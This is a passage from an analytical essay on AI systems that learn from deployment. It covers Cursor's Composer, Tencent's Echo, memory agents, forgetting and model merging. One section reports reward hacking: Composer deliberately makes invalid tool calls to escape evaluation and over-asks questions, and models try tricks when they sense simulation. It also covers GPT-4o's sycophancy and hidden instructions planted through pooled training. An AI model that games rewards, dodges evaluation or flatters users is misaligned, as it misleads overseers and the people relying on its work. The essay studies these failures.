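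The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative change, as it appears to be, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer. So Tab seems to have learned mostly when not to make a suggestion. That is useful, since bad suggestions interrupt people, but it is a modest kind of learning. The accepted suggestions could also have become longer or better, but an acceptance rate doesn't measure that. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a more informative measure for Copilot, a rival product. The number of characters that users accepted and kept rose 20%, and the acceptance rate rose 12%.

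### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is a much larger model that works as an agent. It reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. Cursor applied the same approach to it under the name "real-time RL" (RL is reinforcement learning). In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the loop:

1. Programmers work with the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights.
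2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the programmers' reactions into reward signals.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the weights, and updates them.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark of programming tasks, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version, and the loop starts again.

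Each loop takes about five hours, so Cursor could release more than 1,700 versions in a year. The developers in AI 2027 reach only daily updates, though their models learn from a much wider range of jobs.

Cursor already had simulated programming environments to train in, but it also trained on sessions with real users. Jackson and colleagues explain that the user, unlike the computer, is hard to simulate. Training on real sessions removes the errors caused by simulating the user badly.

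To measure the effect, Cursor ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one. In the test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and replies came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the margin of error or how long the training had run. They also don't say whether the percentages are relative. If they are, and 80% of edits stayed in the code before, almost 82% did afterwards. The faster replies are convenient, but they aren't evidence of greater ability.

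So learning from deployment works in a commercial product, but the gains Cursor measured are small. We also can't tell from a single comparison whether another month of the same training would have added as much again, so we can't place Composer on a learning curve.

Composer's large improvements came with new training runs. Techzine's *Cursor launches Composer 2 with state-of-the-art coding* gives CursorBench scores of 38.0 for Composer 1, 44.2 for Composer 1.5 and 61.3 for Composer 2, and attributes Composer 2's score to better pre-training and to reinforcement learning on long tasks. These scores can't be compared directly with the survival rate for edits, but Cursor's own explanations also link large improvements to new training. Cursor attributed Composer 2.5's improvements, released in May 2026, to more training, harder simulated environments and new learning methods. Cursor's *Introducing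 Grok 4.7* attributes that later model's gains to a larger base model and a longer training run on problems that take many hours.

User sessions do reach those training runs, but more slowly. Cursor and SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including programmers' interactions with their code and tools. Waymo similarly collects recordings centrally and trains a new driver on them. How much of Grok 4.5's ability came from the Cursor data is unknown, because the model, the data and the amount of training all changed at once.

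### Why Cursor doesn't rely on live users alone

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, discussed the limits of live training in the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Programmers won't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback from them. A company can therefore use live training only to improve a model that is already good. Composer learns to reason and use tools in simulation before any user sees it.

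Live training also wastes computing power, because chips sit idle while Cursor waits for users' reactions. Another problem, which Fallah and colleagues described, is that real work allows only one attempt at each task, while in simulation the model can make 16 or 128 without annoying customers. Cursor compensates by training on many sessions. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy enough that each update needs a large batch of them before they can see progress.

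Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, called live training "the cherry on top". Cassano hoped it would one day contribute more.

Learning from live users may at first get harder. Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit. As agents take on jobs that last many hours, reactions will arrive less often, and it will be harder to tell which of a thousand steps led to the praise or complaint. Cassano expects that the five-hour cycle will eventually have to lengthen for this reason. Jackson and colleagues say that a user who judges a finished job gives a clearer verdict than one who judges a single edit, though an AI that did a year's audit would get very few verdicts.

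Because Composer learns from large batches, it also doesn't learn from individual corrections the way a colleague does. If a programmer tells it that her company never uses a certain library, her correction is a tiny part of an update that improves the average session. The building firm's owner who explains the pallet deposit to an AI bookkeeper wants the bookkeeper to remember it tomorrow. Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could help, but would give up some of the pooling that the deployment route depends on.

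Cassano's reason for building Composer also conflicts with the idea of one model for every job. He compared a model to a storage drive with room for a limited number of bits. Cursor wanted to use all of them for software engineering inside Cursor, to get good results from a smaller, cheaper model. This argument is more about cost than about what is possible. Within months, Cursor moved toward broader use. It markets Grok 4.7 for documents and spreadsheets as well as code, and publishes the model's scores on legal and clinical tests.

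### Echo learns from what programmers wrote instead

A model's developer can learn how good a suggestion was from whether the programmer accepted it, but not what would have been better. Programmers also provide that information when they go on to write the code they wanted. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent used this information to train a code-completion model.

When a programmer pauses, Echo records the text before and after the cursor, then tracks what changes between them. The programmer may accept, change or ignore the model's suggestion. Once the programmer moves on to another part of the project, Echo treats the code between those two pieces of text as the right answer to the original request. A second AI model shortens this code to the length of a sensible suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code, passwords and cases where it is unclear whether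 the model should have suggested anything. Tencent then trains the completion model to produce the answer directly.

Dong and colleagues tested this on CodeBuddy, a Tencent product with more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, and then with users outside the company.

| Measure | Before Echo | With Echo |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, Tencent Cloud | 25.7% | 35.7% |
| Share of code written by the model, Tencent Cloud | 35.2% | 38.3% |
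| Suggestions accepted, outside users | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| Share of code written by the model, outside users | 36.1% | 40.6% |

The most encouraging result for the deployment route is that what the model learned from one company's programmers also helped programmers elsewhere, in every major language tested. So, at least in code completion, much of what a model learns at work isn't specific to the employer.

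But the model's share of the code grew much less than its acceptance rate. At Tencent Cloud, the acceptance rate rose by 39% in relative terms and the share of code by 9%. As with Tab, some of the improvement may have come from making fewer unwanted suggestions.

It is also doubtful that accumulating experience caused the rise. The acceptance rate rose over five months, during which Tencent's engineers kept improving how they extracted, rewrote, checked and mixed the data. The main training set was fixed at 50,000 examples, about the number of requests CodeBuddy receives in half an hour. Better selection by engineers probably explains most of the rise.

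In a separate test, Dong and colleagues varied the amount of data from 30,000 to 200,000 Python examples, and report that performance kept improving without levelling off. That range is less than sevenfold, and there were some outliers. The score measured how closely the model's output matched reference code, so it doesn't show how useful the suggestions were. The researchers also suggest that experience of this kind could become the main source of "superhuman agents", but nothing in their experiments supports that. Echo is trained to match the code its users ended up with, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge is sometimes a quick hack that the programmer meant to fix later. A model trained this way will surpass its users only in speed and in how many of their solutions it has seen.

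### How Composer gamed its reward

A model trained on a reward learns whatever raises the reward, including behavior its developers never intended. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Jackson and colleagues give two examples from Composer in production.

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, which must follow a valid format. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, since it looked like a malfunction. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because the example would be discarded and the failure wouldn't count against it. The engineers fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and scoring them as failures.

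The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and Composer couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, which is sometimes the right thing to do. But the reward never penalized asking too many questions, so the model would have kept asking more and editing less. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits in its monitoring and changed the reward.

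In both cases Composer had learned to avoid being evaluated. Echo had a similar problem. When Dong and colleagues trained on too many examples in which the correct response was to suggest nothing, the model became "lazy" and stayed silent when it could have helped. Tab's reward for silence is zero by design, and this works because someone chose a sensible threshold. Any AI worker trained on the quality of what it attempts will have the same incentive to avoid difficult tasks. For example, an AI bookkeeper could achieve a low error rate by sending every difficult invoice back to the owner.

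Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make cheating riskier for the model. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas a real programmer who gets no working code will complain. Jackson and colleagues treat each attempted hack as a bug report. Their argument has some merit, and models also cheat in simulation. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, and The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor found more reward hacking as a result. Cassano said that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and try out tricks in the simulated one.

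But users can only complain about what they notice. If Composer writes code that works today and fails in a year, the satisfied user keeps the edit and the reward is high. Jackson and colleagues' argument holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", and nobody knows how to guarantee that it does.

The repairs also matter for Patel's argument because people found both problems and redesigned the reward. They did so in a field where software can check much of the work automatically and the staff are experts in the job the model is learning. A model that learned every occupation would need a trustworthy reward in each. If engineers have to build and fix each reward by hand, small tasks such as spotting Patel's macrophages won't be worth the effort. A human-like learner might not need this help if it could judge its own work, an ability Greenblatt finds weak in current models.

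### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience shows what can happen when the people giving feedback can't easily check the work. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model since May 2024, rather than retraining it every few hours, and each update combined several changes to the training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went into the 25 April update. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers on many things, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful. This time it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier chats and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

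Together, the changes made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had probably made it worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so although the ratings are the most likely cause, the evidence doesn't establish how much they contributed.

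The update had passed OpenAI's checks. It did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding and general behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before release and said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the test results over their impression and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

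The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT, which reduced the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Willison (2025) found that account "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one that followed, which he compared to a good engineering report on an outage. In the longer account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements look fine, and to take its testers' impressions more seriously.

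The A/B test failed because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then judged the result partly by that approval. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. Waymo uses its separate Critic to avoid this problem. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), which tried to copy Tab's method outside Cursor, has the same weakness. It raised a small model's score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but an AI judge stood in for the users and also marked the final test.

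Approval is a poor measure of good work when the person approving can't see the result. Programmers are in a better position than most people because they can run the code. But Cursor's figure for dissatisfied follow-ups would also fall if Composer became better at reassuring people. Reassurance is less likely to raise the figure for edits that stay in the code, although code can also survive because nobody looked at it again. The building firm's owner is in a worse position than a programmer. An AI bookkeeper that always finds a reason to report a higher profit will please the owner every month until a tax inspection shows that the profits were overstated.

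A company could train on the result of the tax inspection instead, but such results are slow and rare. Approval is fast and plentiful, but training on it pushes the model toward answers its judges like. That may be good enough for routine work. But training on approval seriously limits any model that is supposed to become far better than people, because by then its judges will often be unable to tell whether an answer is brilliant or just persuasive.

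### Can anyone test a model that changes every day?

Most proposals for regulating AI assume that a developer trains a model, tests it and then releases it. In the August 2026 predictions on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that this order no longer holds under continual learning. He shared Yejin Choi's worry about tests run before release, and applied it to a model that changes every day as it learns from millions of work sessions. He thought it would make more sense for governments to inspect AI companies monthly or quarterly, and saw this as a reason not to write safety rules into law yet.

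He also pointed out that nearly all current methods for making models behave well are designed for frozen weights. He knew of little research on how to keep a model from drifting into deceptive behaviour while its weights keep changing. If copies pool what they learn from different customers, a hostile customer might also plant a hidden instruction that spreads to everybody's model. Cursor's large batches give some protection against one eccentric user, but less against thousands of coordinated accounts.

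Patel is right that a single test before the first release isn't enough for such a model, but testing before each release can still be useful. Cursor tests every version within the five hours, before releasing it. Automated tests can keep up with frequent updates, and a company can also train daily but release less often.

The timing of the big improvements also counts against Patel's view for now. Composer gained 17 points on CursorBench between versions 1.5 and 2, after a new training run, whereas live training moved its measures by a few per cent. As long as most new abilities come from new training runs, a test for dangerous abilities is still most likely to find something new just before a major release. This would change if live learning became as powerful as Patel expects.

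Quick automated tests can't find a problem that nobody thought to test for. GPT-4o passed its tests, and people needed about two days of real use to notice the fault. Releasing a version every five hours, Cursor could have put out nine or ten more in that time, each trained on users' reactions to the faulty one. Going back to the last good version would then have meant discarding all of them.

Slow drift is another danger. Suppose a company rejects an update only if it lowers a safety score by more than 0.1%, because smaller changes are indistinguishable from noise. With an update every five hours, there are 144 in a month. If each one lowered the score by just under the limit, the score would fall by about 13% in a month, and every update would pass the check. Comparing each version with a fixed reference, as well as with the version before it, would catch this with little extra work.

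Monthly inspections would catch it too, and they would give experts time for probing that takes more than five hours. But they are a poor substitute for tests before release. OpenAI released and withdrew the sycophantic model within a week, so a monthly inspection would most likely have missed it. An inspector who sees one version in 144 also has to assume that the others were similar, and a company that knows the date can prepare for it. Inspectors would learn more from records of every change to the reward and every test result since the last visit. A law could require automated tests on every update and a full examination whenever the model's abilities have grown by a set amount, without having to single out one special moment.

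But holding each update back for a week of tests slows a company's training, because Tab and Composer learn best from reactions to their current version. By Patel's account, competitors would use that week to pull ahead. A company is unlikely to accept the delay for long unless its rivals have to as well, and that would require the kind of regulation he wants to postpone.

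## Experiments with agents that learn from their work

Patel's argument begins with an AI that learns a job as well as a person does. Cursor's live training, which uses large batches of sessions, falls well short of that. In 2026, several research groups tested agents that try to learn from much less data, mostly in simulated banks, shops and help desks.

### Where a lesson can be stored

Suppose again that the owner of the building firm explains the pallet deposit to the AI bookkeeper. The simplest place to keep the lesson is a file outside the model. The bookkeeper writes down that this supplier's pallet deposits are refundable, and a search program retrieves the note when a similar invoice arrives. A skill file works the same way but can also include a short program for the model to run. The model's weights never change, and anybody can read, correct or delete the lesson. But the search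 program has to find the note every time, and the model has to follow it correctly.

The lesson can also go into an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Researchers call the usual kind LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If W is one of the model's grids of weights, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + B·A

Training leaves W unchanged and adjusts only B and A, which are much smaller. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. Transformer compares the memory an adapter needs to that of one short iPhone video, so a developer could keep a separate adapter for every building firm.

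The third option is to retrain all the weights. This gives the model the most room to learn new skills, but also the greatest risk of losing old ones. It is also expensive to retrain a model separately for each customer. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel estimated that a model such as DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when it is writing more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A single user with a private copy might need over 100 times as much computing power for the same work. Full retraining therefore suits either a very large employer or one model that everybody shares.

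### A bank clerk that takes notes

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested how much notes can help an agent. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the note-keeping system they used. Their agent worked for a simulated bank, serving customers played by another AI model. The agent could search about 700 policy documents, and it succeeded only if it left the bank's database in exactly the right state.

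The agent attempted each of 97 requests four times, each time in a fresh conversation. After every conversation, it wrote one rule for what to do in a particular situation. In one version of the experiment, it found out only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
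|---|---|---|
| No notes | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Notes based on success or failure alone | 10.3% | not tested |
| Notes based on corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| The other model's finished notes | 28.9% | 31.4% |

The improvement appeared on repeated requests. With corrections, Sonnet solved 26 of the 97 requests on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. Without notes, its success rate stayed flat.

An agent can learn from a single correction, but it does so unreliably. Without notes, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the requests. After seeing the right answers, it solved only 22 of them at least once. When it did solve a request, it failed the same request about a third of the time on the next attempt. A bank clerk who had seen the correct steps for a case would probably do better, though Tablan and colleagues didn't test people. When the only feedback was whether it had succeeded, Mistral Large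 solved five of the 84, because knowing that an attempt failed doesn't reveal what would have worked.

A more serious problem for Patel's argument is that lessons from one request didn't seem to help with others. Late in the first round, the agent already had notes on most of the other requests, yet its results for that round were about the same as without notes. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each request depends on its own rule. They may be right, but that would mean the agent learned particular cases without becoming better at banking in general. The feedback was also always correct, which it wouldn't be in a real bank.

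The notes did transfer between models. Sonnet improved by reading notes that a much weaker model from another company had written. This counts against Patel's prediction that changing AI provider will be like firing an experienced employee. If the experience is in a file the customer owns, the customer can give it to the next provider's model.

### Skills saved as programs

*SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lessons from one task help with different ones. The agent worked through tasks from a benchmark called WebArena on five websites, including a shop, a forum and a map.

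When a task seemed to have gone well, the system cut its record of the actions into stretches of two to five and asked a model which might be useful again. It saved each stretch the model picked as a skill, made up of a description and a program. One skill might open the account menu, choose the address settings and wait for the form to load. The system then tested each skill by repeating the original task with the program in place of the separate actions. At every step of later tasks, the agent could choose among five skills that suited its goal and the page it was on.

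With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the success rate rose from 28.1% to 37.6%, and the average task took 4.8 steps instead of 6.0. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, it rose from 16.5% to 24.2%. Reusing past work in general accounts for part of the gain, since the best earlier method had already reached 33.9% with GPT-4.1 and 22.3% with Qwen3-4B.

That earlier method also did better on GitLab, a site for managing code. Li and colleagues suspect that tasks there depend more on what the user has already done, so a short sequence of clicks leaves out something important. They kept a separate skill library for each website to stop skills for one site from interfering with work on another, so they didn't test whether skills from the shop help on the forum. A model that is supposed to learn every job would have to transfer skills between jobs, or at least keep what it learns for one from interfering with another.

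### How notes go wrong as they accumulate

An agent's notes can make it less reliable over time even though its weights stay the same. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested ten memory systems over 50 sessions of simulated conversation, about 122,000 tokens in all. They introduced facts in the early sessions, later changed some of them and added many similar ones, and then checked which questions each agent could still answer.

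They distinguish four problems. An agent that rewrites its notes to keep them short may drop a detail it will need later, as Claude Code did when its summary left out the reason for Patel's improvement. The agent can retrieve a similar entry instead of the right one, and so confuse one client's budget with another's. It can answer with an outdated value. And when a company replaces the model that maintains the notes, the new model may discard things the old one kept.

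The table shows the first three problems for three of the memory systems, each with an older and a newer model.

| How the agent remembers | Model | Facts missing from memory | Accuracy lost to similar entries | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the full record | GPT-4o mini | 0% | 37 points | 57% |
| Searches the full record | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 29 points | 56% |
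| Repeatedly condenses its memory | GPT-4o mini | 88% | 16 points | 19% |
| Repeatedly condenses its memory | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88% | 23 points | 13% |
| Manages its own notes | GPT-4o mini | 76% | 17 points | 50% |
| Manages its own notes | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1% | 3 points | 4% |

The last two rows support people like Nathan Lambert, who expect better models to solve the problem. When the model decides what to write down, a newer model loses almost nothing over 50 sessions. Zhu and colleagues explain that a stronger model fixes only the parts of the work it does itself. It can't use a note that the search program fails to find.

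Fifty sessions is short compared with a career, though, and memories with a tight size limit deteriorated under every model. Changing models can also make a memory lose facts. In the worst case, the share of stored facts that a memory kept was 64 percentage points lower after a switch between two Claude models than without the switch.

The results also come from direct questions, such as what the user's gym is called. Agents did worse when the user asked for an email to "my gym" and the agent had to realise that it needed the name. Most of the failed replies looked complete, and the agent asked for the missing information in only a minority of them. An employer could therefore go a long time without noticing that an AI worker's notes had deteriorated.

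### Can every skill be written down?

Patel thinks notes have a more basic limit, which is that some skills can't be learned from text alone. He imagines a series of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries to play, then writes down what she learned for the next. Patel argues that however many students take a turn, no text will let the next one play well on the first try. He expects many workplace skills to be like this.

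He is surely right about saxophone students, but AI agents differ from them in important ways. The banking agent already knew how to talk to customers and use the bank's tools. It mainly lacked the bank's rules, which are easy to write down. Unlike a music student, an agent can also save a skill as a program and run it perfectly the next day, as SkillAny's agent did with its clicks.

The experiment in *CLaaS* comes closer to Patel's example. Fallah and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, a set of complicated rules to obey while another AI tried to talk it into breaking them. The other AI changed its approach as Qwen improved. Qwen's instructions already included the rules, so missing instructions didn't cause its failures.

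Without any learning, the model kept to its rules in 27.2% of the tests. Showing it examples from earlier conversations didn't help (24.1%). Fallah and colleagues then trained an adapter on the conversations as they happened, and the score rose to 75.2% with only 100 scenarios in total. On scenarios the adapter hadn't reached yet, the model averaged 61.2%, compared with 28.3% when it only saw examples, so the adapter had learned something general about resisting manipulation.

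This is good evidence that some lessons work much better when they are trained into a model's weights than when they are given as text, at least for a small model. It is weaker evidence that the lessons can't be written down, because the model in the comparison saw example conversations, whereas Tablan's agent distilled each conversation into a rule. A stronger model with better notes might also have done well, so Mowshowitz's point about students with millions of words of notes still stands for many skills. The experiment also covers only one task.

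Learning from so few conversations required reusing each one many times. With one training method, results improved as conversations were kept for more updates, up to 25, but became unstable beyond that. By then the model had changed so much that its old conversations were a poor guide to its current behaviour. The best method still worked when conversations were kept for 50 updates. It uses the model as its own teacher and can learn from feedback in words as well as from a score.

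### A model that learns overnight from its users

Fallah and colleagues could automatically check whether the model had obeyed its rules. Most workplaces have no such check, so the attempts worth learning from must be chosen another way. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when that choice is wrong. Kongsilp used very small models, of the kind that could run on a phone, and trained an adapter every night on the attempts accepted that day. There were 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

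In most of them, the model worked as a shopping assistant in a simulated online store, handling 30 requests a day. It initially scored 13 out of 100. When it learned from attempts that had truly succeeded, it reached 62 within a week, and in a year-long run it stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks. It is encouraging that more than 300 further nights of training didn't destroy the skill.

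But the model had mainly learned a simple skill, which was to finish the job. Before training, it bought something in 19% of the tests and usually wandered around the shop until it ran out of steps. Afterwards it bought something in 99% of them, but the average quality of its purchases fell slightly.

The model did badly when it judged its own work. In the year-long test it also received the user's reaction, and its score rose to about 52 in the first week. By day 14 the score had returned to its starting level, and it ended the year at 5. Kongsilp tried four adapter designs, some intended to protect earlier learning, and none stopped the decline. Across these experiments, between 17% and 47% of the lessons that self-judging models accepted were failures. Greenblatt's remark that models are bad at judging their own work applies strongly here, though larger models may judge themselves better.

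Kongsilp next gave the decision to a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. This judge sometimes mistook politeness for success. When one shopper who had received nothing thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left, it gave the attempt full marks. Three of five runs collapsed after learning from such thanks on the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs did nearly as well for two weeks as runs that used the true results, then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60. At least 90% of their lessons were sound, but the judge accepted only about two a day, compared with 20 in runs that used the true results. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined.

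The results were worse in a customer-service test where users couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. Unlike the ChatGPT users who liked being flattered, these users sincerely thanked the agent for failures because they didn't know it had failed. Failed conversations supplied 80% of what the agent learned, and the larger of the two models went from completing 23% of tasks to completing 4%.

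Even learning only from true successes made that model worse overall. Its score on airline requests rose from 28% to 35%, but its retail score fell from 11% to 6%. Its score on telecom, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Nearly three quarters of its lessons were about airlines, where it already succeeded most often. There were only three runs, and the airline and retail changes are small enough to be noise. But telecom scores fell in all six runs of this kind across both model sizes.

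This would be a problem for the deployment route if larger models behave the same way. A widely deployed model will succeed mostly at jobs it already does well, so it will get better at those jobs and worse at others unless the developer balances what it learns across jobs.

### Why new training overwrites old skills

Forgetting like this comes from how training works. A model with two weights is enough to show it. Suppose it calculates its answer as

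y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The payroll task has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, and the right answer is 2. If both weights are 1, the model gets it right. Now the developer trains it on an invoice with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for which the right answer is 3. Only w₁ affects that answer, so training raises w₁ to 3. The model now gets the invoice right, but its payroll answer has changed from 2 to 4.

The model could have learned both skills, because setting w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 gives both right answers. But training on invoices alone includes no payroll examples, so it doesn't adjust w₂. Large models have billions of weights, and many of them affect several skills at once.

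Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, which would lead the two-weight model to the solution that works for both. Kongsilp used replay for recent lessons, as did Fallah and colleagues. The developer has to keep the old examples and know which ones matter. Another method makes it harder to change weights that were important for earlier tasks. In the two-weight model, this would protect the payroll task but make the invoice task harder to learn.

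The brain seems to use separate systems for learning. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and with little overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly. Google's Nested Learning imitates this with some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. It was tested on models with at most 1.3 billion weights, and Bing Liu thinks the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". In a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan proposed that in-context learning might itself reduce forgetting. A model that can identify its current task from context could confine changes to the weights that matter for that task.

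Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is much more confident. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. Continual backpropagation also keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units to random values.

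That algorithm mainly addresses a different problem, which Sutton and Dohare describe in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. When standard networks keep learning for a long time, they learn more and more slowly, until they hardly learn at all. An AI bookkeeper with this problem might still do the payroll perfectly but never learn about the pallet deposit. Resetting idle units helps the network keep learning, and leaving the useful ones alone may preserve some old skills. But ordinary training still changes the units that remain. The two-weight model has nothing idle to reset, so its payroll answer would still go wrong.

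Another of Sutton's ideas seems more relevant to forgetting. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines a design in which every weight has its own step size, which controls how far an update can move it. The system learns these step sizes too, so it could learn to leave alone the weights that old skills depend on. This might work, but Oak Lab has not yet reached its goal of a trillion-weight mind that never stops learning. Nobody has yet demonstrated a cure for forgetting in a large language model, so "totally curable" is still a prediction, made by the founder of a company that depends on it.

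### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer, which quotes both, reports that some people online wondered whether Anthropic had found something others had not.

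By December 2026 companies were selling products that learn from use in limited ways. These included Cursor's models and a platform from Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees that investors valued at $300 million. A customer connects an open model to its own software, and Trajectory collects feedback on the model's work and retrains it automatically. Inc. Russia reports that the legal AI company Harvey uses the platform to teach models the finer points of contract analysis, and that Trajectory has several competitors, including Thinking Machines Lab. The retraining usefully specialises a model for one customer's work, and it depends on feedback that the customer can supply.

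Researchers had also made progress in putting new knowledge directly into a model's weights. A Georgia Tech team invented news events for 2030 to 2035 and had one model write training material about them for another. Inc. Russia reports that after training on this material, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions about the events correctly, compared with 54% for a competing method. Looking up the answer still sometimes worked better for exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed. The team hadn't yet tested the method on a continuing stream of real news.

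In another experiment, a model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights directly, without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) gives the model's best gain as 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems. Learning on the job requires gains to accumulate, but each session in this experiment started from the original weights.

Douglas's forecast looks wrong on this evidence, unless a specialised model that retrains on one company's feedback counts as satisfying. None of these systems learns an unfamiliar job from a few explanations, keeps the lessons for months and still does its old work as well as before. In August 2026 Patel still wrote about continual learning as something that didn't work yet. Amodei's statement is too vague to score, although he has a point that simple methods have gone further than one might have expected. Patel's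 forecast for 2026, that there would be real progress but it would still fall well short of human learning, has held up best so far.

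## Pooling what many copies learn into one model

If a developer built an AI that learned on the job as well as a person does, each copy would have only its own experience until the developer combined what the copies had learned. People can't merge their minds, so this step is the main difference between Patel's AI workforce and a very large human one. In his August predictions on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel conceded that combining many versions of a model may be harder than updating one user's version, but he expected that "in due time that too will be solved".

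### Three ways to combine two bookkeepers

The two-weight model that forgot how to do payroll can illustrate the methods. It calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On the payroll task, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. On the invoice task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. This time, two copies start with both weights at 0. One trains only on payroll and ends with weights of 1 and 1. The other trains only on invoices and ends with weights of 3 and 0.

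The most reliable method is to collect both copies' records and train one model on all of them. The trained model has the weights 3 and −1, which get both tasks right. Waymo and Cursor pool experience this way. But the developer needs everybody's records in one place, and has to keep mixing in old records so that the model doesn't forget what it learned from them.

A developer can also combine the weights directly, without the records. Averaging the two copies gives weights of 2 and 0.5, so the merged model answers 2 on the invoice instead of 3, and 2.5 on the payroll instead of 2. Google researchers proposed a better version, called federated averaging, in 2016. They wanted to train a shared model on people's phones without collecting their data. Each phone trains its own copy for a short time and sends back the weights, and a server averages them:

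w = Σ (nₖ/n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the weights from phone k, nₖ is the number of examples on that phone, and n is the total number. The server sends the average back to the phones and the process repeats. In the bookkeeping example, many such rounds would gradually bring the weights to 3 and −1, but averaging once after a year of separate work would not.

Task arithmetic, which *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) traces to a 2023 paper by Ilharco and colleagues, adds up what each copy changed:

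W = W₀ + λ · Σ (Wᵢ − W₀)

W₀ is the starting model, Wᵢ is copy i after training, and λ scales the total change up or down. With λ at 1, combining the two bookkeepers gives weights of 4 and 1, and both answers are wrong (4 and 5). The method works much better when skills depend on different weights. If payroll used only the second input, the copies would have learned (3, 0) and (0, 2). Adding these would give a model that does both jobs perfectly, while a plain average would halve both weights and give half the correct answer on each job.

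In distillation, a central model practises each task and learns to imitate the copy that specialises in it. The payroll copy answers 2, the invoice copy answers 3, and the central model uses these answers to find the weights 3 and −1 without seeing the records the copies learned from. Millidge's "hive mind", as Patel described it, would learn from its agents this way.

### Merging more models brings less and less

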